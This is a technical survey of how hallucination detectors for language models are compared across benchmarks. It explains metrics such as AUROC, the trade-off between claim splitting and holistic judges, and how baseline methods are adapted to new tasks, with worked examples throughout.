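# Comparing hallucination detectors across tasks and model versions: adapted baselines, converted metrics and confounds

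## What hallucination detectors do and what comparing them requires

A hallucination detector is a program that checks text from a large language model and returns a verdict or score for whether the text is false or unsupported. Large language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations, and this can produce fluent sentences whether or not they are true. Researchers have built many detectors, and a paper that proposes a new one usually compares it with several older ones in a table of scores. Such a table is harder to interpret than it looks, because the older detectors were often designed for a different task, different language models and a different form of output, and had to be changed before they could be included.

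### What counts as a hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, well-formed output that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. This definition involves two properties, and an output can have one without the other. Faithfulness is support by a given source, such as an article the model had to summarise. Factuality is agreement with the world. They give the example of a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. If the model answers "Charles Dickens", it contradicts the reference text, which they call an intrinsic hallucination. If it names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, the answer may well be correct, but the reference text has no such date, so a strict check of support counts the addition as an extrinsic hallucination. Conversely, a summary that repeats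 an error in its source is faithful but false.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of the test sets for detectors, makes explicit that judging a statement depends on the evidence used. That evidence may be a supplied source, a set of retrieved documents or a dated record of world knowledge (dated because facts change), and it may support the statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. A detector that uses only a source article as evidence cannot detect errors in that article, while one that relies on general knowledge may accept a true statement that the article doesn't support.

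### The main families of detector

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by the access they need to the generator, the language model whose output they check. Black-box detectors need only text, gray-box detectors also need token probabilities, and white-box detectors need the model's internal signals. Detectors within each class differ considerably in how they work.

Claim verification pipelines break a text into small statements and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a response into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and look for support in a chosen knowledge source, in their case Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with the list of facts $A_y$ and the source $C$, the score is

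$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A response and a source go in, and a share between 0 and 1 comes out, with high values meaning few errors. The formula assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not conflict with itself. It has no term for the links between facts, where an explanation can fail even if each fact is true. Min and colleagues meant the score to grade generators, so they average $f(y)$ over the prompts that a model answers; ChatGPT's biographies came to 58.3%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the model's score as supported facts divided by all facts generated. Read literally, that is a different average. Given one response with 9 of 10 facts supported and another with 20 of 40, the first formula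 yields 0.70 and the second 0.58.

Sampling methods give the generator the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers disagree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares a response with 20 further samples, using no external source, and gives each sentence in the response a score, in most variants between 0 (grounded) and 1 (hallucinated). In the prompted variant, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the mean of these values.

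Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, also begins with repeated samples but groups them by meaning. Two answers fall into one group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The method adds up the probabilities within each group, obtaining $p(c \mid x)$ for meaning $c$ and question $x$, and computes

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x).$$

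Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings, because the first two answers are merged. If the generator's probabilities are unavailable, one can count the samples with each meaning instead, and *HalluScan* (2026) divides the resulting entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples so that it lies between 0 and 1. The method gives one score per question, not one for each sentence of an answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) limits its claim to "confabulations", which are arbitrary errors that change with the random seed. The method misses a common misconception that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then low.

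Judge models are language models prompted to give a verdict. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), the judge receives an article, a question and an answer, and labels the answer "hallucination" or "no hallucination" according to whether the article supports every part of it. The "blind judge" in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) receives only the question and the answer. It must look for signs such as suspiciously specific details and internal inconsistency, and it returns a hallucination probability from 0 to 1. The first judge therefore tests faithfulness, while the second tests something closer to plausibility. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that judges can themselves produce unsupported judgments.

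Token-probability scores use the generator's own distribution, on the idea that invented content tends to appear where no continuation was very likely. For a sentence of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_J$, Manakul and colleagues compute the average of $-\log p_j$ and its maximum, which comes from the least likely token. The two can rank sentences differently. A sentence with token probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.65 and a maximum of 2.30, while one with four tokens at 0.5 has 0.69 for both, so the second sentence is riskier by the average but less risky by the maximum. Neither score has an upper limit, so neither is a probability of hallucination. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, add that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so it is a weak signal of truth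 unless normalised.

Azaria and Mitchell's method is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next) and estimates the probability that a statement is true. They trained it on labelled statements about several topics and tested it on a topic left out of training. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train probes that estimate the probability that each token belongs to a fabricated name, date or citation, and score each such item by its highest token probability. The two methods therefore score units of different size, and a high score indicates truth in the first but hallucination in the second.

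### Labels, thresholds and what AUROC measures

Researchers test a detector against labels, which are verdicts from people or a judge model that they treat as correct. They also compare a new detector with an existing one, called a baseline. Obeso and colleagues, for example, report 0.87 for their linear probe on one generator and 0.71 for their baseline, a version of semantic entropy that they adapted to long texts. A threshold is the score above which a detector's user treats a text as hallucinated.

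The figures 0.87 and 0.71 are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure in this field. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, suppose three hallucinated texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.55 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (all but 0.4 and 0.55), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the detector flags texts that score 0.5 or more, it classifies three of the five correctly. Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but no text then reaches 0.5, so the detector gets only the two correct texts right.

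AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely scores match observed frequencies. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are hallucinated. AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, the share of hallucinated texts in the test set, as long as the mix of texts within each class stays the same, but accuracy does. Annotators of the SelfCheckGPT data marked 73% of 1,908 sentences as containing some error, so a program that flags every sentence is 73% accurate on that data. The same program would be 50% accurate on Azaria and Mitchell's evenly split statements, where 73% accuracy would be a real improvement over flagging everything.

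### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov put these dependencies into one formula. A benchmark, meaning a set of test items together with the rules for labelling and scoring them, is $B = (D, p, g, \mathcal{L}, \lambda, \mu)$, and the reported score of detector $d$ is

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right], \qquad \hat{\ell} = \Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big).$$

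Each test item has an input $x$, an output $y$ from a generator, the available evidence $E$ and a label $\ell$. The detector processes the first three. The mapping $\Pi$ converts whatever it returns into a prediction $\hat{\ell}$ in the benchmark's format, $\mu$ compares the prediction with the label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over items. (Taken strictly, the average over single items fits accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of items, so for it the formula is shorthand.)

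The first component, $D$, is the distribution of test items, including the questions, the generator, the evidence, and the number and kinds of errors. Provenance, $p$, is how the hallucinations got into the data. Belikova and Rykov call it natural if a generator made the errors in ordinary use of the task, and semi-natural if the benchmark's makers set up conditions that provoke errors. For example, PsiloQA's makers withhold the context that a question requires. Synthetic hallucinations are inserted by somebody. A detector may do well on these by picking up traces of the insertion, so its success may not carry over to natural errors.

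Granularity, $g$, is the unit that carries a label, which can be the whole response, a span of characters or words, or a single claim. Some benchmarks combine several levels. The label space, $\mathcal{L}$, is the set of permitted labels. Many benchmarks have only two, so a contradiction and an invalid inference look the same in their results. The SelfCheckGPT data has three grades of accuracy. RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, separates conflicts with the documents from baseless additions and marks each as evident or subtle. Belikova and Rykov describe benchmarks along three axes, which are provenance, granularity and typology, their word for the distinctions that labels draw.

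The annotation rule, $\lambda$, determines which label an item gets, and small details in it can affect many items. When two annotators of the SelfCheckGPT data disagreed, the item got the worse label. Obeso and colleagues count an item as hallucinated if their labelling model finds insufficient information about it, whereas Li and colleagues leave out responses in which the generator declined to answer. The metric, $\mu$, comes last. Even for spans alone, several metrics are defensible, and they can give the same prediction very different scores.

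The remaining term, $\Pi$, is not one of the listed components, but it causes much of the trouble. It includes thresholding, splitting a text into claims, projecting a verdict onto a span, and aggregating several scores into one. Suppose SelfCheckGPT assigns the four sentences of a response scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the benchmark requires one verdict for the response, with a threshold of 0.5. Averaging the scores gives 0.325, so the response passes, but taking the maximum gives 0.9, so it fails. Both mappings are legitimate. Because the notation does not specify $\Pi$, two researchers with the same detector and benchmark could report different values of $S(d;B)$ without either making a mistake. Sentence scores can be combined into a response score, but a single verdict on a response does not show which sentence is at fault.

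Published results show that the ranking of detectors can change with the test setup. Farquhar and colleagues, averaging over 30 combinations of tasks and generators, report an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for naive entropy, which ignores meaning. Li and colleagues later compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy, a close relative of the naive version, on question answering with four newer generators. Length-normalised entropy scored higher on all four; on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it scored 0.661 and semantic entropy 0.625. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question, while Farquhar and colleagues had drawn ten, and some of the questions were different. It is not possible to tell from the two papers which of these changes produced the reversal.

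Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the meaning of the target, the granularity, the label space, the alignment procedure (their name for $\Pi$), the metric and the distribution of items are all "sufficiently compatible". They set no threshold for "sufficiently", so the condition works better as a checklist than as a test. Two detectors on one benchmark already meet most of the condition because they share the items, the labels and the metric. But the alignment procedure can differ for every row of the table, and when a baseline comes from another task, someone other than its designers usually devises the procedure.

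A comparison can thus go wrong when the detector and the labels have different targets. The detector may check whether a source supports the text while the labels record whether the text is true, or it may check facts when the error is in the reasoning. A new prompt or missing evidence can make an adapted baseline weaker than the published detector. Errors can also arise when $\Pi$ reduces many scores to one. The metric may reward a property that only some of the detectors were built to have. Labels may be wrong, or may correlate with some feature of how the data was made. One model writes the text being tested and another is often part of the detector, and changing either can alter the ranking. Manakul and colleagues found that their prompted variant worked with the strongest GPT-3 model of the time, but a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA could not do the consistency check.

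## Why checking claims one by one can miss a faulty explanation

An explanation can be wrong even if a claim checker finds every individual statement in it true. The error may be in whether one event caused another, whether a conclusion follows from what came before, or whether the evidence is strong enough for a diagnosis. A detector that verifies only the individual statements can miss these errors. If a benchmark's labels record whether the explanation as a whole is wrong, such a detector will score badly there, even if it is very good at finding false statements.

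### How the links between claims get lost

Suppose someone asks a language model why Earth has seasons. It answers that Earth's orbit is elliptical, that its distance from the Sun varies, that sunlight is stronger when Earth is nearer, and that this causes the seasons. The first three statements are true. The last is false, because the seasons result from the tilt of Earth's axis. Earth is nearest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter.

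A claim checker first passes the answer to a splitter, normally a language model prompted to list the facts in a text. The splitter may return all four statements, or only the three about the orbit and the sunlight, leaving out the last as a remark that connects them. The checker then computes the share of claims that its source supports, as in FActScore. The answer scores 3/4 if the splitter kept the causal sentence and 3/3 if it didn't, even though the text, the source and the verifier are the same.

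Many checkers also rewrite each claim before verification so that it makes sense on its own. "This causes the seasons" needs a rewrite because "this" refers to an earlier sentence. A faithful rewrite would be "The changes in sunlight that come from Earth's varying distance cause the seasons", which is false. But if the splitter writes only "Changes in sunlight cause the seasons", a verifier would probably accept it, since Earth's tilt does change the sunlight reaching each hemisphere over the year. The faulty answer would then score 4 out of 4, even though the splitter dropped none of its claims.

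After splitting a text into statements, some checkers discard those they cannot verify. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks comments from peer reviews against the paper under review. For natural-science reviews, its splitter labels each statement as a claim about the paper, general knowledge or an opinion, and the system normally verifies only the claims about the paper. This suits its purpose, because a paper's text cannot settle whether its argument is "unconvincing". But people often phrase objections to reasoning as evaluations, so those objections usually go unchecked. The splitter also records each comment's conclusion, but the system scores only the premises.

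Counting the true claims removes still more information. An explanation that correctly names the tilt but gets one date wrong can score 3/4, the same as the answer that gets the cause wrong. If the model adds six true facts about Earth's orbit to its faulty answer, the score rises to 9/10, although the explanation is no better.

### Kinds of explanation-level failure

The seasons answer describes two real events but wrongly presents one as the cause of the other. An explanation can also contain an invalid step, where the conclusion does not follow from the earlier statements, even if it is true. For example, an answer might argue that all planets orbit the Sun in ellipses, that Earth does too, and that Earth is therefore a planet. A claim checker would find support for all three statements, but the argument is invalid because many comets also orbit the Sun in ellipses.

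A conclusion can also go beyond the evidence, even when it is correct. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, call this epistemic overreach and measure it in explanations of data from phones and wearable devices. They selected 829 cases in which a US college student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent baseline. Three language models received records from the unusual day and the two days before it, and explained what might have happened. The researchers tested three levels of evidence and two prompts. The open prompt asked for a cause, while the bounded prompt told the model to keep to the evidence, mention missing data and separate observation from inference. This produced 14,922 explanations.

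A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it treated a co-occurring signal as a cause. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". It averaged 0.168, 0.139 and 0.142 on the three datasets with the open prompt, and 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090 with the bounded prompt. Under the open prompt, the three questions about unsupported causes had the highest "yes" rates (between 0.295 and 0.394), while mistakes about the order of events were rare. So the models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause, such as stress, that the records did not support. More evidence did not reliably lower the score. On StudentLife, the dataset with the richest personal context, the open-prompt score stayed at about 0.17 at all three levels of evidence.

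These averages do not show what share of explanations overreach, and a single invented cause can be flagged under several of the 16 questions. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether any overreach was present. That figure does not measure how often people agree with the judge model, which scored the full set.

Hedged wording makes overreach particularly hard for a claim checker to detect. Zhu and colleagues count "may suggest stress" as overreach if nothing in the records points to stress. But a verifier with access to general knowledge could reasonably mark the claim that low activity may suggest stress as supported, and so miss the overreach.

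Finally, an explanation may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful, though the word can also mean unsupported by a source document. *Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose revenue starts at $200 million and grows by 15% a year for three years. A model might compute the compound growth, which gives $304 million, or it might multiply 15% by three and round to 50%, which gives about $300 million. If it took the shortcut and then wrote out the compound calculation, every line of its explanation could be true and every step valid. No checker could detect the mismatch from the text alone, whether it checked claims one by one or read the explanation as a whole.

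Sahoo and colleagues flag an explanation $E$ as hallucinated if it is plausible but unfaithful:

$$\text{Halluc}(E) = \mathbb{I}[P \ge 4 \text{ and } F \le 2].$$

The plausibility score $P$ starts at 1 and gains a point for each of five features: at least 10 tokens, at least 20 tokens, two or more structuring words such as "first", two or more keywords from the question, and some word overlap between adjacent sentences. The faithfulness score $F$ also starts at 1 and gains a point for each of four features: at least 30% of the question's keywords, the predicted answer, enough shared words between consecutive steps, and a connecting word such as "because". The criterion flagged 0.5% of the explanations for 999 questions that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had answered.

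That low rate is weak evidence about faithfulness in the sense defined above, because no feature of $F$ depends on how the model computed its answer. An explanation that repeats the question's keywords and states the answer already has $F = 3$, so the criterion cannot flag it even if it is false. The researchers report that their cut-offs agreed best with human annotations, but a person reading an explanation cannot see the computation either. The paper also reports the model's accuracy inconsistently, giving more than 70% in the abstract and an exact-match rate of about 1% in the results table.

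### Results from mathematics, code and medicine

A detector may do well on factual statements and poorly on reasoning for reasons other than the kind of error. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) tests several detectors on factual statements in the SelfCheckGPT biographies and on reasoning in solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. All the detectors discussed below compare a text with other samples from the same generator. They use SelfCheckGPT's prompted method, except for one variant that scores a text by how rare its words are in those samples.

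The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding correct texts. Precision is the share of selected texts that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct texts that the detector selects. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of correct texts in the data, which is 27% for the biographies and 14% for the mathematics. For AUROC, they would give 0.5.

| Detector | Biographies | Mathematics |
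|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word frequencies | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Prompted GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.75 | 0.31 |

The word-frequency method is no better than chance on the mathematics. GPT-4o leads on the biographies but falls well behind GPT-3.5 on the mathematics. GPT-3.5 leads there with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the reversal does not depend on the prompt. For finding incorrect texts, prompted GPT-3.5 gets 0.93 on the biographies and 0.96 on the mathematics, but the value for random scores also rises, from 0.73 to 0.86, so the higher result may not reflect better detection.

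The biography and mathematics tests differ in more than the type of task, so the results do not establish that methods for checking facts fail on reasoning. Each biography sentence has its own label, while one label covers a whole mathematics solution and depends mainly on whether the final answer matches the human one. The tests also differ in which models generated the text and in the share of errors. GPT-3.5 did the first round of answer matching for the mathematics labels, which may have favoured it as a detector, although human annotators reviewed the results. GPT-4o judged solutions it had written itself. Muhammed and colleagues attribute the gaps between their metrics on the mathematics to the dataset's imbalance, but their experiment does not separate that cause from the others.

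*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets in which experts marked long solutions as correct or flawed and, for most of the data, located or described the errors. For multiple-choice science questions, the experts gave the number of the first wrong step. In CELS, a set of 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, at least two reviewers examined every sentence and noted any that seemed illogical, untrue, true but misleading, or otherwise seriously wrong. They judged each sentence with the rest of the argument in view. A checker that verifies isolated facts could therefore miss a sentence that is true but misleading, and score lower as a result.

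In the programming dataset, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether 648 short programs solved their problems. For each program, one argument reached the right verdict, and annotators found faults in 323 of these 648 arguments, about half. Labeling the arguments by their final answer would have marked all 323 as good. The share of faulty arguments is not a natural error rate, because Recchia and colleagues obtained many of the arguments by telling the model which verdict to defend.

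People also found such arguments hard. As a human baseline, the researchers compared one expert's description of the fault in an argument with the reference description. The two matched in 59.6% of cases on the main set of arguments, but in only 26.4% on faulty arguments with the right verdict. Some of that gap may come from ambiguity about what is wrong with an argument. If experts rarely agree on this, a detector's low score is partly a result of the labels.

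These groups define failure differently, so they would judge the seasons answer differently. The CELS reviewers would fault the last sentence. Muhammed and colleagues' answer matching would mark the whole response as seriously inaccurate. Under Zhu and colleagues' questions, the cause would count as unsupported and the answer possibly as too certain, even if the cause turned out to be right. Sahoo and colleagues' criterion could not flag the response, because it mentions Earth and the seasons and states its answer. A detector's score for "faulty reasoning" on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on another.

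### The case for splitting, and a test of it

Splitting a text has a practical advantage that a single verdict lacks, which is that it localizes errors. A person who learns that one claim out of twenty looks false can go and check that claim. There is also a good reply to the charge that splitting loses the reasoning, since a splitter can write an inference down as a claim of its own. An argument from premises $p_1,\dots,p_n$ to a conclusion $c$ relies on the further claim

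$$(p_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } p_n) \Rightarrow c,$$

and a checker can test this too. For the argument about planets, the unstated general claim is that anything moving round the Sun in an ellipse is a planet, and comets refute it. In the seasons answer, the causal link already has its own sentence, so the splitter only has to keep it. On this view, poor splitting loses the links, and better splitting would recover them.

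The reply works for the seasons, because a checker can look up their cause in an encyclopedia. It is less convincing for the sensor data, because no source records why a student slept badly. It also doesn't help with an unfaithful account, which may not include any statement about the model's computation for a splitter to extract. A checker built to look up facts also needs a new prompt to judge whether a step follows, because that is a different task.

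Song and colleagues compared the two approaches. In PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 reads a review comment without the paper and lists up to six premises, including any the comment only implies. Jev, a cheap model that returns the probability that a statement holds in a document, then checks each premise, and the lowest probability is the comment's score. In the alternative, a holistic judge, GPT-5.5 reads the paper and the comment together and estimates the probability that the comment's main criticism is correct. The table shows the AUROC of each.

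| Reviews and type of error | Errors | Holistic GPT-5.5 | PremiseCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing, factual | 308 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Machine learning, factual | 46 | 0.669 | 0.687 |
| Natural science, factual | 65 | 0.678 | 0.675 |
| Natural science, judgment included | 315 | 0.578 | 0.535 |
| Machine learning, judgment included | 16 | 0.815 | 0.599 |

On the language-processing reviews, the two approaches perform almost equally well. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.029 to +0.023, within the 0.03 margin the researchers had set in advance. PremiseCheck costs about half as much. For factual errors in the other two fields, the intervals are well over 0.15 wide, so the similar scores do not show that the approaches perform equally well. Both approaches are also weak, since 0.63 is not far above guessing.

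The last two rows use labels that also count errors of judgment, such as an unimportant concern or an unreasonable request. PremiseCheck is behind on both. The gap in natural science is small but statistically significant, while the large gap in machine learning is based on 16 errors. Errors of judgment are not the same as invalid reasoning, but in both cases a comment can be wrong without making a false statement about the paper. A holistic judge at least has a chance of noticing such errors.

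Splitting comments into premises helped Jev but not MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for fact-checking. On the language-processing reviews, Jev scored 0.499 when it judged whole comments and 0.630 when it judged PremiseCheck's premises, while MiniCheck-7B fell from 0.595 to 0.540. MiniCheck-7B rejects many correct premises, and when the lowest premise score decides the result, one wrong rejection is enough to reject the whole comment. MiniCheck-7B therefore leads Jev by about 0.10 on whole comments but trails it by 0.09 on premises, so which detector looks better depends on whether the comments were split first.

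### What goes wrong in the splitter

Three annotators examined 164 of PremiseCheck's failures and assigned each to the earliest stage that explained it. They attributed 59 to the splitter. Of the 85 false alarms in the sample, 21 came from a premise that added a claim the reviewer had not made, 12 from a premise about the wrong object, and 7 from a premise that depended on a vague expression of quantity. Of the 79 missed errors, 19 occurred because the splitter omitted or weakened the mistaken claim. The annotators' independent choices agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 for the stage, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so these counts are approximate.

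One false alarm closely resembles the problem with "this" in the seasons answer. A reviewer had described evidence from "paper", probably meaning some other publication. The splitter wrote "the paper", which the verifier interpreted as the one under review. This made two premises false, and Jev gave each a probability of 0.03, although experts had labelled the comment correct.

The splitter's prompt matters too. On the machine learning reviews, the prompt that Song and colleagues had written for language-processing reviews gave an AUROC of 0.608, while a prompt designed to produce fewer premises gave 0.687. With only 216 comments in the test, that difference is uncertain, but it is larger than most of the differences between detectors in the table above. Under the first prompt, the splitter had to include the general knowledge "that the reasoning needs", whereas under the second it could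 add at most one such premise and no inferences of its own. The version with less of the unstated reasoning scored better because it raised fewer false alarms. This weakens the case for writing every inference down as a claim, since each added claim is another chance for error.

Only 2 of the 79 missed errors had no single faulty premise, but this is weak evidence that explanation-level failures are rare, because the sample could hardly have contained many. The main benchmark excluded errors of judgment. In the machine learning part, the labels come from ratings of individual premises, and an argument counts as wrong if its lowest-rated premise falls below the midpoint of the scale. PremiseCheck also scores a comment by its lowest-scoring premise, so the system and the labels follow nearly the same rule.

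The same experiments suggest that the two approaches detect partly different errors. On the language-processing reviews, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.56 when each processed all of a review's comments together. In that setting, holistic GPT-5.5 scored 0.678, PremiseCheck scored 0.690, and an average of their rankings scored 0.715, a significant gain over holistic GPT-5.5 alone.

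### Why a verdict on the whole does not give verdicts on the claims

A comparison may need to go in the other direction, for example when one detector scores single claims and another judges whole texts. Going from claims to a text requires a rule for combining scores. Going from a text to its claims is impossible without further information. Let $v_i = 1$ if claim $i$ is false and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a text counts as hallucinated if it contains any false claim:

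$$Y = \max(v_1, \dots, v_n).$$

Four claims can be true or false in $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and 15 of these give $Y = 1$. A verdict of "hallucinated" therefore rules out only the combination in which every claim is true. If the verdict also covers faulty links that are not among the claims, it does not rule out even that combination, because an explanation can fail while every listed claim is true. The share of supported claims is slightly more informative. A score of 0.75 means that one of the four claims lacks support, but it could be any of them.

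Copying the verdict to every claim would be a poor substitute, because it would label three true statements in the seasons answer as false. The surgical part of CELS suggests that this problem can be large in practice. Half of its arguments defend the wrong answer, yet the reviewers jointly marked only 598 of the 2,383 sentences as flawed. If the arguments for wrong answers contain half of the sentences, about half of their sentences were not marked as flawed, even if all 598 flawed sentences are in those arguments.

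One could ask the judge model which part of the text is wrong, but its answer would also need checking, because a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct reason. Recchia and colleagues scored models separately on whether they recognised a flawed solution and whether they identified the error that experts had found. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions, but clearly worse at identifying the error. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

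The remaining option is to rerun the holistic judge on each claim, where it may perform very differently. Jev's AUROC was 0.50 on whole comments from the language-processing reviews but 0.84 on single premises that people had written out from machine learning reviews.

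## How baselines are adapted to a task they were not built for

Jev's two scores came from giving one unchanged model different units of text. Most baselines need that kind of change, or a larger one, before they can be compared on a new task. For example, a detector built for summaries has no instructions for judging a trivia answer, and a method that scores questions doesn't produce a score for a single claim. The people who make these changes are usually developing a rival detector, so it matters what each change preserves, what it loses and whom it is likely to favour.

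### Rewriting the prompt

*ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) describes an early comparison of detectors from the company Galileo. Galileo's own detector, also called ChainPoll, asks GPT-3.5 whether a text contains a hallucination, typically five times, and uses the share of "yes" answers as its score. Two of the baselines, G-Eval and GPTScore, used prompts that named a specific task, such as summarisation. G-Eval asks a language model to rate a text from 1 to 5 under written guidelines. GPTScore places an instruction such as "write a factually consistent summary" before a text and measures the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

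The comparison used four datasets. CovidQA and DROP include documents with each question, and DROP's questions require steps such as subtracting one number in a passage from another. TriviaQA and a set of user requests from the Open Assistant project have no documents. When a baseline's original prompt did not fit the task, Friel and Sanyal replaced its references to summaries with ones to the new task and otherwise changed little.

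Such a light rewrite keeps the method's structure and rating scale but can change what the method checks. G-Eval and GPTScore had both compared a text with a source. TriviaQA provides no source, so the same rating must now measure whether an answer is true. This seems to have had little effect on G-Eval, whose average AUROC was 0.584 with documents and 0.574 without. GPTScore dropped from 0.558 to 0.489, slightly worse than random guessing. A light rewrite tends to favour the new detector, because its developers wrote its prompt for these tasks.

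### Changing the unit checked

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, adapted semantic entropy to score single claims instead of questions, in order to test whether the method notices fabrications that follow an earlier fabrication. The adapted version draws 25 fresh responses to the same prompt. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, then compares each response with the claim. The three stances take the place of the groups of meanings. If $n_s$ responses take stance $s$, the score is

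$$H = -\sum_{s} q_s \log q_s, \qquad q_s = \frac{n_s}{25}.$$

The adapted version keeps the resampling, the entailment model and the entropy formula, but it groups responses by their stance on the claim instead of by their meaning. Suppose the claim is that a chemist was born in 1950. Five responses agree, and the other 20 give 20 different years. Grouping by meaning yields 21 groups and an entropy of 2.90, a sign that the model is guessing. Grouping by stance yields two groups, agreeing and disagreeing, and an entropy of 0.50. The adapted version would also give 0.50 if all 20 disagreeing responses named 1960. Its score cannot exceed 1.10 because it has at most three groups, whereas 25 responses with distinct meanings would score 3.22 under the original grouping.

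The entropy also doesn't distinguish support from contradiction. It is zero if every response supports the claim, if every response contradicts it, or if none mentions it. SelfCheckGPT's prompted variant would return 0 for unanimous support and 1 for unanimous contradiction. Missing mentions are a particular problem in long answers, because a new response may not contain the same details.

For the generator Qwen3-8B, false claims that began a run of fabrications had a mean score of 0.255, while those that directly followed had a mean of 0.167, close to the 0.168 that a split of 24 responses to 1 would give. Chakrabarti interprets the drop as a blind spot in any detector that relies only on the generator's own distribution. That may be right, but if later claims are more specific, fewer fresh responses will mention them, and that alone would lower the adapted score. The comparison also covers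 only false claims, so it cannot show whether the score became worse at separating them from true ones. Chakrabarti explicitly does not claim to outperform named detectors, which seems right given this design.

Combining sentence scores into a response score causes a different problem. Friel and Sanyal average SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores, but their labels count a response as hallucinated if it contains any hallucination. Suppose a ten-sentence response has one false sentence, which scores 1, and nine others that score 0. Its average is 0.1, so it is rated less likely to contain a hallucination than a correct one-sentence answer that scores 0.2. Averaging therefore puts the baseline at a disadvantage when responses vary in length, though taking the maximum would make it more sensitive to a single mistaken sentence score.

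### Replacing the underlying model

G-Eval originally used GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Friel and Sanyal ran it with GPT-3.5, which ChainPoll also uses, and expected the change to help G-Eval because GPT-3.5 was generally considered stronger than text-davinci-003. That is reasonable, but they report no run with the older model to confirm it. They also left out the GPT-4 version because of its cost, so a reader who can afford GPT-4 learns little from the G-Eval row about how G-Eval would perform with it.

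The swap to GPT-3.5 changed G-Eval's scoring rule as well as the quality of the judge. G-Eval normally weights the ratings 1 to 5 by the probabilities the model assigns to them. OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5 at the time, so the method had to fall back on averaging 20 sampled ratings.

Giving every method the same model does not necessarily make a comparison fair. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) run their detector, HallDetect, and all baselines that need a language model on the same three small models. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on a consumer graphics card. This equalises the hardware, but the compression does not affect every method equally. HallDetect uses the compressed model only to list the claims in a text, and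 a separate NLI classifier, trained for entailment, then verifies them. The judge baseline uses the compressed model to reach its verdict.

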